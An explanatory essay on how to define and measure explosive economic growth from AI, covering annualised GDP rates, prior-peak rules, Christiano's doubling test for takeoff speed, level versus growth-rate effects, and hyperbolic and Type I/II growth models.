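BEA publishes quarterly growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output rose by 7.5 percent between the second and third quarters of 2020, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). Four quarters at that pace would raise output by about a third, but the rise followed a fall of 9.0 percent in the second quarter, or 31.4 percent at an annual rate. The table uses the figures BEA published at the time, except in the last row.

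| Comparison | Change in US real GDP |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 against the second, at an annual rate | +33.4 percent |
| Third quarter of 2020 against the second | +7.5 percent |
| Third quarter of 2020 against the third quarter of 2019 | −2.9 percent |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2020 against the four before | about −2.3 percent |
| Third quarter of 2020 against the peak in the last quarter of 2019 | −3.4 percent |
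| Average per year, 2019 to 2024 | +2.4 percent |

The fourth row assumes that output grew steadily during the earlier four quarters at 2.4 percent a year, its pace in late 2019. A calendar-year figure is the same kind of comparison, with the quarters fixed as January to December, and it was also negative for 2020. Output would have had to grow about 15 percent in the fourth quarter alone to match the 2019 total.

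After a quarter in which output falls at an annual rate of 31.4 percent, the economy needs a quarter of growth at an annual rate of about 46 percent to get back to where it was (1 / 0.686 = 1.46), because the rebound starts from a smaller base. Annualising therefore makes a fall and a rebound at similar rates look as if they cancelled out when they did not.

Even the 33.4 percent depends on how one measures output. Gross domestic income, the total that people and firms earn from production, equals GDP in principle, but the two are estimated from different data and rarely match. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 25.8 percent in the same quarter, and the average of the two rates is 29.6 percent, just under the threshold.

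A longer window doesn't exclude a rebound if it starts at the bottom of a slump. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025) gives average growth of 4.5 percent a year from the second quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2025. From the late-2019 peak to the same quarter, growth averaged about 2.2 percent a year. Anyone who quotes a multi-year average should therefore describe the state of the economy in the starting year.

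Annual totals cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a short burst of fast growth. Suppose growth switches from a 3 percent pace to a 30 percent pace on 1 January and switches back a year later. Output in the last quarter of that year is 30 percent higher than a year earlier. But the total for the year is only 19.4 percent above the previous year's, because most of the extra output comes late, and the next year's total is up 12.1 percent. Neither figure reaches 30 percent. If the fast pace lasts for a second year, that year's total is up 30 percent. A definition that requires 30 percent growth in annual totals therefore requires that pace to last about two years, even if its author meant to require only one.

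Some definitions deliberately require a much longer period of fast growth. The one that Clancy and Besiroglu debated requires at least a decade, which rules out short booms. Under that definition, a forecast that explosive growth will be complete by 2040 implies that it will start by 2030.

### The prior-peak rule

The definition Erdil and Besiroglu use excludes rebounds by requiring annual real GWP to exceed "130% of its maximum value over all previous years". This differs from requiring more than 30% growth over the previous year only after a fall in GWP, because otherwise the previous year's value is the maximum.

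Suppose world output is 100, falls by 20 percent to 80, and then rises by 35 percent to 108 the next year. Growth of 35 percent passes a 30 percent threshold, but output is only 8 percent above its old peak, so the rule excludes this rebound. To meet the rule, output would have to rise from 80 to more than 130 in a year, which is growth of more than 62.5 percent. After a fall of d (as a fraction), growth from the bottom must exceed 1.30 / (1 − d) − 1.

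| Fall from the peak | Growth needed the next year |
|---|---|
| None | 30 percent |
| 5 percent | 37 percent |
| 10 percent | 44 percent |
| 20 percent | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 160 percent |

The rule also changes how to interpret world growth in 2021. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, so the 6.5 percent rise in 2021 left it a little over 3 percent above its 2019 level.

It would probably take a catastrophe to cause a world slump deep enough for the prior-peak rule to matter, but national economies have had slumps that deep. In 2011 civil war stopped most of Libya's oil exports, and its real GDP fell by half or more. Existing oil fields reopened in 2012, and GDP rose by 85 to 125 percent, depending on the estimate. That exceeds nearly any threshold for explosive yearly growth. But output was still below its 2010 level on all the main estimates, so Libya had no growth in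 2012 under the prior-peak rule.

By contrast, the rule counts Guyana's 62.3 percent growth in 2022, because its economy had no slump to recover from and each year of its oil boom took output to a new record. The rule excludes only recoveries, so it would also count the American war economy of 1941–43 at a 15 percent threshold and Ireland's growth in 2015 at a 20 percent threshold. Only a measure that covers the whole world would exclude growth from oil booms and relocated patents. The next section discusses whether a one-off jump to a new record should count.

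The rule can mistake a rebound from a long slump for explosive growth. Technology can keep improving while output is depressed, so a recovering economy may be able to produce far more than it did at its old peak. If the world's capacity to produce kept growing at 3 percent a year while a disaster held output down, it would be 30 percent above the old peak after about nine years. A sudden return to full capacity after that would satisfy the rule, even though it would be mostly a rebound. One could compare output with its earlier trend instead of its earlier peak, but then people would have to agree on the trend. A peak is a published number, so it works better for a forecast that someone has to settle, and writers of bets have adapted the rule for that reason.

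### Measuring speed in doublings

Another way to avoid choosing a window is to ask how long output takes to double. The window then shortens as growth speeds up.

The best-known test of this kind comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" here means the transition from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has an overwhelming influence. As Kokotajlo quotes the test in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expected slow takeoff because he thought somewhat weaker AI would greatly speed up growth before the most powerful systems arrived.

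Doubling in four years takes growth of 18.9 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano's test therefore measures how abruptly growth reaches a rate far above the usual threshold, not whether growth becomes explosive. If the world economy grew by 30 percent a year for decades, it would never double within a year, so the test would never give a result.

"Before" has to mean that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the definition automatically, because output would also have doubled over the four years ending with it, provided it had not fallen earlier in those years.

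Even a takeoff that counts as slow by this test could feel very fast. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. The table shows that case, assuming human output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
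| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 5.7 percent |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.5 | 118.6 | 10.7 percent |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.5 | 146.8 | 23.8 percent |
| 4 | 112.6 | 112.6 | 225.1 | 53.3 percent |
| 5 | 115.9 | 337.7 | 453.6 | 101.5 percent |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4 and doubles again by year 5, so takeoff counts as slow. But the four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling begins. Anyone who waited for the first doubling as a warning would have no time to act on it, whereas a 15 percent threshold would have given a signal a year earlier. The classification is also sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, total output would have risen only about 1.7-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and takeoff would count as fast.

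Kokotajlo applied the test to historical GWP estimates by checking whether output had ever doubled in n years without an earlier doubling within 4n years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no recorded doubling in the previous 24,000 years. Estimates for such early dates are very sparse, so these cases are weak evidence that growth can accelerate this abruptly.

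A third candidate shows why doublings also need a prior-peak rule. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. This would be an exception if output had not doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Part of the doubling after 1300 was recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* discounts growth around 1350 for the same reason.

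If world output halved and then recovered within a year, as Libya's nearly did, the recovery would be a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. It would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test even if AI had nothing to do with it. Requiring output to reach twice its highest earlier level would exclude such rebounds.

### Revisions and late figures

All these tests use figures that are published late and then revised. BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends and its second about a month later. BEA's *Release Schedule* lists 29 October and 25 November for the third quarter of 2026. A government shutdown delayed the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 by nearly eight weeks, to 23 December.

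Revisions to quarterly estimates can be large relative to ordinary growth. The estimate of US growth in the second quarter of 2025 rose from 3.0 percent to 3.3 and then 3.8 percent, all at annual rates. BEA (2026) halved its figure for the last quarter of that year, from 1.4 to 0.7 percent. Revisions of this size would rarely decide whether a year of growth had passed 30 percent, because a change of 0.7 points in one quarter's annual rate changes growth over four quarters by less than 0.2 points.

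Each autumn BEA typically revises its estimates for the past five years to add more complete data and improve its methods (BEA 2026). The figures published in 2020 imply that American output fell by 10.2 percent from its peak to the second quarter of that year. The 2025 update put the fall at an annual rate of 17.4 percent over two quarters, or 9.1 percent in total. The 2026 update did not change that estimate because it goes back only to the first quarter of 2021 (BEA 2026).

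Revisions to a past peak matter as much as revisions to the latest year. Suppose output goes from 100 to 131, which passes the prior-peak rule. If statisticians later raise the earlier figure to 101, growth falls to 29.7 percent and the later year no longer passes, even though its own output estimate hasn't changed. A definition should therefore specify which edition of the data to use.

The delays would matter more if growth were faster. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the 2023 tax returns of corporations, partnerships and sole proprietorships are scheduled to enter the accounts in September 2026. At 30 percent annual growth, output would be 2.2 times as large after three years, so the best evidence on business income would describe an economy less than half the current size. The preview also announces a new price index for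 the software that households buy. When AI makes up much of output, a change like that could alter measured growth far more than it does now.

World output figures take longer to compile than American ones because they require data from every country, and statisticians initially use estimates for countries that publish late. If world growth jumped to an annual rate of 30 percent in January 2030, measured growth for 2030 would be about 19 percent. Even if every country published as quickly as the United States, the first annual figure of 30 percent would appear in early 2032, when world output would already be about 70 percent larger than at the start of 2030.

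## Separating a one-off jump from a lasting rise in the growth rate

Suppose output is growing at 3 percent a year when a new technology doubles it within a few years, after which growth returns to 3 percent. In every later year, output is twice what it would have been, but it grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect. A growth-rate effect permanently changes the growth rate, for example from 3 to 4 percent. A permanent increase in the growth rate eventually raises output more than any one-off jump, but an economy growing at 4 percent would need 72 years to overtake one that started at the same size, immediately doubled its output and kept growing at 3 percent. A rapid level effect can also push growth far above 30 percent for a few years, and people disagree about whether that counts as explosive growth.

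### Why growth fades in the Solow model

The standard account of level effects comes from the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. In symbols:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

growth rate of K = s × Y/K − δ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, while s is the share of output that people save and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. A 1 percent rise in capital raises output by α percent, and economists usually put α at about a third. Because α is less than one, doubling the capital stock less than doubles output. As capital accumulates, Y/K falls, so each unit of capital yields less new saving, and capital growth slows until it matches the combined growth of labour and technology.

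Suppose labour grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent, capital wears out at 5 percent, and people save 20 percent of output. Capital and output both grow by 3 percent a year. If people then start saving 40 percent, capital growth jumps to 11 percent and output growth to 5.7 percent.

| Years after the change | Growth rate | Output compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 percent | 1.00 |
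| 10 | 4.1 percent | 1.19 |
| 20 | 3.6 percent | 1.29 |
| 30 | 3.3 percent | 1.34 |
| 50 | 3.1 percent | 1.39 |
| Long run | 3.0 percent | 1.41 |

Growth stays above its old rate for decades, but the total gain in output is 41 percent. Higher saving can't produce explosive growth in this economy, because growth would start below 14 percent even if people saved everything they produced.

A better technology can raise growth sharply without raising it permanently. If the same capital and labour suddenly produced twice as much, output would double. People would then save twice as much, and capital would build up slowly, as in the table, until output reached 2.8 times its old path. Growth would exceed 100 percent in the year the technology arrived and would be back near 3 percent a few decades later.

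### Why most changes have only level effects

Solow's model takes the growth of technology as given. Later models explain it by research, and in one widely used family of them, which economists call semi-endogenous, ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a simple version:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, A still rises, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A's growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and in the long run it equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

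The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent, so the number of researchers eventually grows no faster than the population. Years of schooling and the share of people with jobs have limits too. A rise in any of these may lift output for decades, but it does not change the long-run growth rate. The policy experiments in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which combines this approach with Solow's, show the same pattern. Moving 10 percent of the labour force out of production lowers output once, by 6.8 percent, and growth stays within 0.15 points of its old rate from the next period on. Faster population growth, by contrast, raises the growth rate permanently.

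The evidence that ideas get harder to find is fairly strong. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by 2010 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones uses a β of 0.2 for semiconductors and about 3 for the American economy as a whole.

These values matter a great deal if AI can do research. Suppose productivity is growing at 1 percent a year when AI multiplies research effort by 30 in one step, and effort then keeps growing at its old rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity growth jumps to 30 percent, then falls to 16 percent after one year and 6 percent after five. In the long run, productivity is 3.1 times what it would have been without AI. With β = 0.2 instead, growth would take about 16 years to fall halfway back to 1 percent.

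Lasting fast growth therefore needs an input that keeps growing fast. The human population is unlikely to be that input, but computing power could be. Restrepo (2025) examines the long-run effects of AI that could do all economically valuable work, and finds that output eventually becomes proportional to computing power and labour, and that the expansion of computing drives growth. An AI that people could copy without limit would have a growth-rate effect for as long as they could keep adding chips, while an AI that did a fixed set of tasks, however well, would have a level effect.

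### How quickly a one-off gain has to arrive

If output rises by a total factor M, spread evenly over T years, it grows by M^(1/T) − 1 a year.

| Total rise | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Longest period that averages 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 15 percent | 7 percent | 2 percent | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 58 percent | 26 percent | 8 percent | 8.8 years |
| Hundredfold | 151 percent | 58 percent | 17 percent | 17.6 years |

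A tenfold rise in output would be among the largest changes in economic history whether it took nine years or thirty, but growth would average 30 percent a year or more only if the rise took less than about nine years. Over thirty years, growth would average about 8 percent a year, similar to China's boom.

Two details shift the limit a little. Level effects are measured relative to the path the economy would otherwise have followed, so ordinary growth comes on top. With 3 percent ordinary growth, a tenfold gain can take almost ten years. The gain is also unlikely to arrive evenly, since new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A tenfold rise spread evenly over fifteen years would mean growth of 17 percent a year. If growth instead climbed steadily for the first half of that period and fell back during the second, growth in the fastest year would be about 35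 percent.

### The argument from rapid automation

Erdil and Besiroglu use this arithmetic to argue that AI could cause explosive growth even if it has no lasting effect on the growth rate. In their toy model, the economy has many tasks, all of which are needed, and a fixed stock of inputs such as workers and machines. AI makes some of the tasks so cheap that their supply is effectively unlimited. A fraction f of tasks resists automation. Output then rises by a factor of

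f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the bottleneck.

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the factor is 100, which comes from two tenfold steps. When ρ is −1, output is inversely proportional to the average of one divided by the input to each task, so scarce tasks weigh heavily. Unlimited supply in 90 percent of tasks removes 90 percent of that average and makes output ten times as large. The workers and machines from those tasks can then move to the remaining tenth, which gets ten times as much input, and output rises tenfold again.

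Erdil and Besiroglu take −1.2 to −0.14 as a plausible range for ρ, based on estimates of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. They conclude that a rise as large as a hundredfold would probably bring explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade. The result is less sensitive to ρ than they imply, because the gain in the formula is at least 1/f however severe the bottleneck. With f = 0.1, output rises at least tenfold. The value of f matters more, and they admit that nobody has good information about it, though they see no obvious reason within the argument why it should be below a quarter. At f = 0.25 and ρ = −1, the gain is sixteenfold and has to arrive within about ten and a half years to count as explosive growth.

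They give two other reasons for caution. First, AI would not be infinitely productive. If it never added more than nine times the existing input to any task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could simulate perhaps 100 million workers at most. Second, the gain could be spread over so long a period that growth never became explosive. They rank this argument for explosive growth below their other two, which rely on AI workers multiplying.

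Other estimates of the gain vary widely. According to Epoch AI, fully automating the work that people can do remotely would double the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and make it more than ten times as large in an optimistic one, which the author thinks more likely. Based on the table above, for annual growth to average 30 percent, the doubling would have to happen in under three years and the tenfold increase in about nine.

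*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model that simulates AI investment and automation. In the model, growth passes 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent once AI has automated roughly half to 70 percent, so it crosses the bar in the middle of the transition. Adding frictions, such as workers who can't change jobs, lowers growth to 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The timing deserves little weight, because the default version predicted 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely.

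### Small estimates as yearly rates

Many economists expect a level effect hundreds of times smaller. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI will raise American productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

Multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost savings there gives an estimate of the gain. Arnon estimates that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP and assumes that automation will be profitable for 23 percent of that, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP. The affected share grows to about 15 percent over two decades, and the savings in labour costs rise from 25 to 40 percent. At the later values, 0.15 × 0.40 gives 6 percent. If labour received 60 percent of the income from those tasks, the gain would be 3.6 percent,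 close to Arnon's figure for 2075.

Someone could quote this one projection as four different yearly rates:

- 0.2 percentage points, the peak contribution to growth, in 2032
- 0.15 points, the average over the ten years to 2035
- 0.07 points, the average over the fifty years to 2075
- a little under 0.04 points, the part that lasts

The last is, strictly speaking, a growth-rate effect, though a tiny one. It arises because the sectors that AI helps most were already improving faster than others, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy.

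Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses much the same method but counts only about 20 percent of GDP as exposed to AI, mainly because it leaves out tasks where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives his result as about 0.07 percentage points a year of productivity growth. Potlogea and Ho put his estimate for GDP at under 2 percent over ten years, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. GDP can gain more than productivity because, as in Solow's model, higher productivity leads to more investment.

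The table adds three other estimates. The think tank Third Way reports the Congressional Budget Office's projection from February 2026. Karger and colleagues give the range that Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024. The last row is the "modest" scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, and its GDP figure comes from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Estimate | What rises | Total gain | Points a year |
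|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity | 0.7 percent in ten years | 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Productivity | 1 percent in ten years | 0.1 |
| Arnon | Productivity and GDP | 1.5 percent by 2035 | 0.15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | 5 to 14 percent in ten years | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | GDP | 1.6 percent by 2030 | 0.4 |

AI would have to add 27 percentage points to raise an economy's annual growth from 3 percent to 30 percent. None of these gains would come close to that, even if the full gain arrived in a single year.

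The gap between these figures and a hundredfold rise comes from different assumptions, since both sides multiply the share of tasks affected by the gain on each. Arnon assumes AI saves up to 40 percent of labour costs on about 15 percent of the economy, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume it removes the cost of 90 percent of all tasks. The smaller estimates are reasonable for recent tools and plausible improvements to them, but they are weak evidence about AI that could do nearly any job. They also leave out any effect on research, which Arnon lists as a limitation. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

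### Whether a jump is enough

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, a single year of growth above the threshold counts as explosive growth. The main advantage of this rule is that anyone can check it. A tenfold rise in output over five years would also overturn most people's lives whether or not growth continued, so a definition that excluded it would be odd for governments to plan with.

The drawback of counting a single year is that a one-off jump would qualify. An economy that grew by 30 percent once and then went back to 3 percent would have fit about nine years of ordinary growth into one. People who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution usually mean a new era of faster growth, which is why the definition that Clancy and Besiroglu debated requires the faster growth to last a decade.

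Requiring the rise to be permanent would be too strict. Growth of 30 percent a year cannot continue forever, so every real episode of explosive growth will eventually turn out to be a level effect. Modern American growth would also fail this test. Charles Jones splits the roughly 2 percent annual growth in output per person since the 1950s into 0.5 points from rising education, 0.2 from more people having jobs, 0.3 from better use of people and capital, 0.7 from a growing share of people doing research, and 0.3 from population growth. By his estimate, only the contribution from population growth can continue indefinitely, and the other 80 percent or more comes from level effects.

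A long series of one-off gains can add up to sustained growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Automating any one set of tasks gives a bounded gain, because the tasks still done by people limit the total gain. Growth continued because firms kept automating more tasks.

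A definition that requires a lasting rise in the growth rate must specify how many years the rise has to last. If growth must be at least 30 percent a year for N years, a one-off gain can qualify only if it multiplies output by at least 1.3^N.

| Minimum run at 30 percent | Smallest total rise that qualifies | One-off gain it excludes, at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3-fold | A quarter |
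| 3 years | 2.2-fold | A doubling |
| 10 years | 13.8-fold | A tenfold rise |
| 20 years | 190-fold | A hundredfold rise |

The last column adds 3 percent ordinary growth to the gain. A ten-year rule excludes the tenfold rise even if it takes only three years, which seems too strict if the concern is upheaval but right if the claim is about a new era. No row directly separates level effects from growth-rate effects, since a hundredfold gain spread over fifteen years would easily pass the ten-year rule even though the gain then stopped.

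As with the threshold itself, a level target works better than a test that every year has to pass. An economy that grew by 40 percent in nine years out of ten and by 20 percent in the other would be 25 times as large, but it would fail a rule that required ten consecutive years at 30 percent. It would meet a target of reaching 13.8 times its previous peak output within ten years. Someone forecasting disruption can reasonably use a single year, but someone forecasting a new era should use about a decade and not rely on the single-year test.

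### Why a few years of data cannot tell them apart

Two economies could both grow 30 percent a year for five years and end up 3.7 times as large, but with different prospects. In one, firms have just automated the last task that AI can do, so growth is about to slow. In the other, robots are building more robots and can keep doing so. The two countries' national accounts for those five years may be identical.

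Whether growth is speeding up or slowing down is also a poor guide to whether a rise in the growth rate will last. In Solow's model, a level effect raises growth most at the start and then fades, but a technology that takes time to spread produces the opposite pattern at first. Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, an eighteenfold rise in five years. If that trend continued, AI would be adding more than 30 points a year before 2040. Arnon instead expects about 0.1, because by then firms will have found most of the profitable uses.

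Even decades of steady growth may not reveal the long-run rate. American output per person has grown at a steady 2 percent, but by Charles Jones's accounting, population growth alone could sustain only about 0.3 percent. If he is right, those decades were a transition that economists could easily have mistaken for a permanent state. How quickly such a transition ends depends on β. If long-run productivity growth is 1 percent, growth that starts at 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway to that rate when β is 3, and about 200 years when β is 0.2.

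Korinek told Axios that we will learn in the next year or two how rapidly AI's capabilities improve, how fast it spreads and how large the productivity gains are. That evidence may be enough to distinguish his modest scenario from his extreme one, though other economic shocks could make the two hard to tell apart. It would not show whether the faster growth will last, which depends on how many tasks are left to automate and whether the machines can keep multiplying without more people.

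Confirming a lasting rise also takes a long time if the rule requires ten years of 30 percent growth. If growth switched to that pace in January 2030, annual totals would not show a tenth year of it until 2040. Statisticians would publish the 2040 total in 2041, when the world economy was already more than ten times its 2030 size.

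## Identifying the shape of the growth curve

An economy that has just grown by 30 percent may keep growing at that rate, speed up for a few years and then level off, or keep speeding up for as long as its resources allow. Many growth theorists care more about which of these paths it follows than about the 30 percent. The table shows the four most important shapes. In the equations, dY/dt is the amount by which output Y rises per year at a given moment, and growth rates are instantaneous unless stated otherwise.

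| Shape | Equation | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster exponential | dY/dt = gY | Stays at g, which is higher than before |
| Acceleration to a new steady rate | dY/dt = g(t) × Y, where g(t) rises to a ceiling G | Rises, then levels off at G |
| Superexponential without a singularity | dY/dt = kY ln Y | Rises without limit but is finite on every date |
| Hyperbolic | dY/dt = kY^(1+e), with e above 0 | Becomes infinite on a definite date |

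### Growth that settles at a steady rate

Growth can settle at a faster exponential rate without any feedback from output to the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a case in which technology does not improve and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Doubling both doubles output, so growth is steady. They put the cost of an AI system that does one person's work at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that price, steady growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, a normal saving rate for a Western country.

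No economy could switch from 3 to 30 percent overnight, so a real case would look more like the second shape. A simple equation for it is dg/dt = c × g × (1 − g/G), where c is a constant and the growth rate g rises more slowly as it nears the ceiling G. Such an economy meets a 30 percent threshold only if G is above 30 percent.

### Type I and Type II explosions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. They note that people who predict a date for "the singularity" often mean different things by it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 seems to mark the start of a Type I explosion, while the writer Vernor Vinge appears to have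 predicted a Type II.

Their Type I example is an economy in which machines do all the work of making goods, while technology keeps improving at its old pace. Output is A × K, as in the earlier case of K robots that each produce A a year, but here A also improves at a rate g. If s is the saving rate and δ the rate at which machines wear out, output grows at

g + sA − δ

Suppose the saving rate s is 20 percent, 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and A starts at 0.35 and improves by 2 percent a year. Growth starts at 2 + 7 − 5 = 4 percent. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 11 percent, and it passes 30 percent after about 78 years. Eventually the term sA becomes much larger than the others, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as it does in the equation dY/dt = kY ln Y.

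A Type II explosion can follow if machines also do all the research, because more output then allows more machines to be built, the machines find more ideas, and the ideas raise output again. In its simplest form, this loop is dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which is the hyperbolic equation with φ in place of e. A reaches infinity in finite time if φ is above zero. If φ is below zero, because ideas get harder to find too quickly, growth slows down. Aghion and colleagues stress that AI might overcome the limits of human researchers without changing how many easy ideas are left.

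If more output from automated tasks can make up for scarce labour in the others, and ideas raise output strongly enough, a Type II explosion can occur even when machines do only half the tasks in production and research. Charles Jones notes in his annotated copy of the chapter that the last step of the original proof of this result was wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the remaining human tasks hold growth back, and neither kind of explosion happens without full automation.

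Trammell and Korinek adopted both terms and put them at the top of a scale of possible effects on long-run growth. AI could lower the growth rate, even below zero; raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did; or cause a Type I or Type II explosion. The scale ranks effects by the shape of the growth curve, not by speed, so a permanent rise in growth from 3 to 40 percent counts as less extreme than a Type I explosion that takes two centuries to bring growth to 10 percent.

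### A hyperbola worked through

Under the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate is kY^e, so it rises with the size of the economy. If output starts at 1 and growth starts at g₀, then k equals g₀ and the solution is

Y(t) = (1 − e × g₀ × t)^(−1/e)

The expression in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/(e × g₀), and output becomes infinite. With growth starting at 3 percent and e = 0.5, that happens after 1/(0.5 × 0.03) = 66.7 years.

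| Year | Output (start = 1) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 percent |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.3 percent |
| 40 | 6.3 | 7.5 percent |
| 50 | 16 | 12 percent |
| 60 | 100 | 30 percent |
| 65 | 1,600 | 120 percent |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300 percent |

Growth reaches 30 percent after 60 years, when output is 100 times its starting level. A statistical agency using annual totals would get the same figure, because output in the sixtieth year is exactly 30 percent higher than in the fifty-ninth. The singularity is then less than seven years away.

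Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so each takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, the next 9.8, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take 66.7 years in total, so output becomes infinite by then.

The dates depend heavily on e, which nobody knows well.

| e | Growth reaches 30 percent | Output by then (start = 1) | Singularity |
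|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Year 120 | 10,000 | Year 133 |
| 0.5 | Year 60 | 100 | Year 67 |
| 1 | Year 30 | 10 | Year 33 |

With e = 0.25, the economy has to grow ten-thousandfold before its growth rate passes the usual threshold of 30 percent a year, and it might well run out of energy or materials first. A model can therefore have a singularity and still predict no year of 30 percent growth in the real world.

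*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the infinite value at a singularity as physicists do, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. The model can still be useful up to then if it fits better than an exponential. History has one apparent case of hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer found that over most of the past million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which amounts to e = 1. In the twentieth century people in richer countries began having fewer children, world growth stopped accelerating, and the hyperbola stopped fitting.

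AI could restore the loop by letting the economy build workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find hyperbolic growth whenever a + λ/β is above 1. The term a measures how output responds to the stock of machines and AI workers (a = 1 means that doubling the stock doubles output), and λ/β compares the returns to research effort with how quickly ideas get harder to find. They use 0.32 for λ/β in the American economy, so any a above 0.68 is enough for hyperbolic growth. Their 30 percent definition of explosive growth depends little on the shape of the curve, since it counts both this hyperbola and the steady exponential in their other model.

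### Why a rising growth rate does not prove a singularity

Economists who model AI research usually start from the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability. In that equation any r above 1 produces a singularity, so growth that accelerates without limit always reaches infinity in finite time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents a choice between decreasing returns, where growth fades to nothing, and increasing returns, where capability diverges in finite time. Ord shows that this dichotomy is a consequence of choosing a power law.

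He replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate, rises without limit as A grows. To find out whether A becomes infinite on a definite date, he adds up the time each small gain takes. At level A, a gain of dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity at t* if the integral is finite and not otherwise. For f(A) = 0.03 × A^1.5 and A₀ = 1, the integral is 66.7, the date in the worked example. For f(A) = A ln A, the integral is ln(ln A), which rises slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite. A grows as a double exponential, A₀^exp(t), whose logarithm grows exponentially.

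The doubling times give the same result. When the growth rate is proportional to ln A, each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Later doublings therefore take times roughly proportional to 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, and the sum of these times grows without limit.

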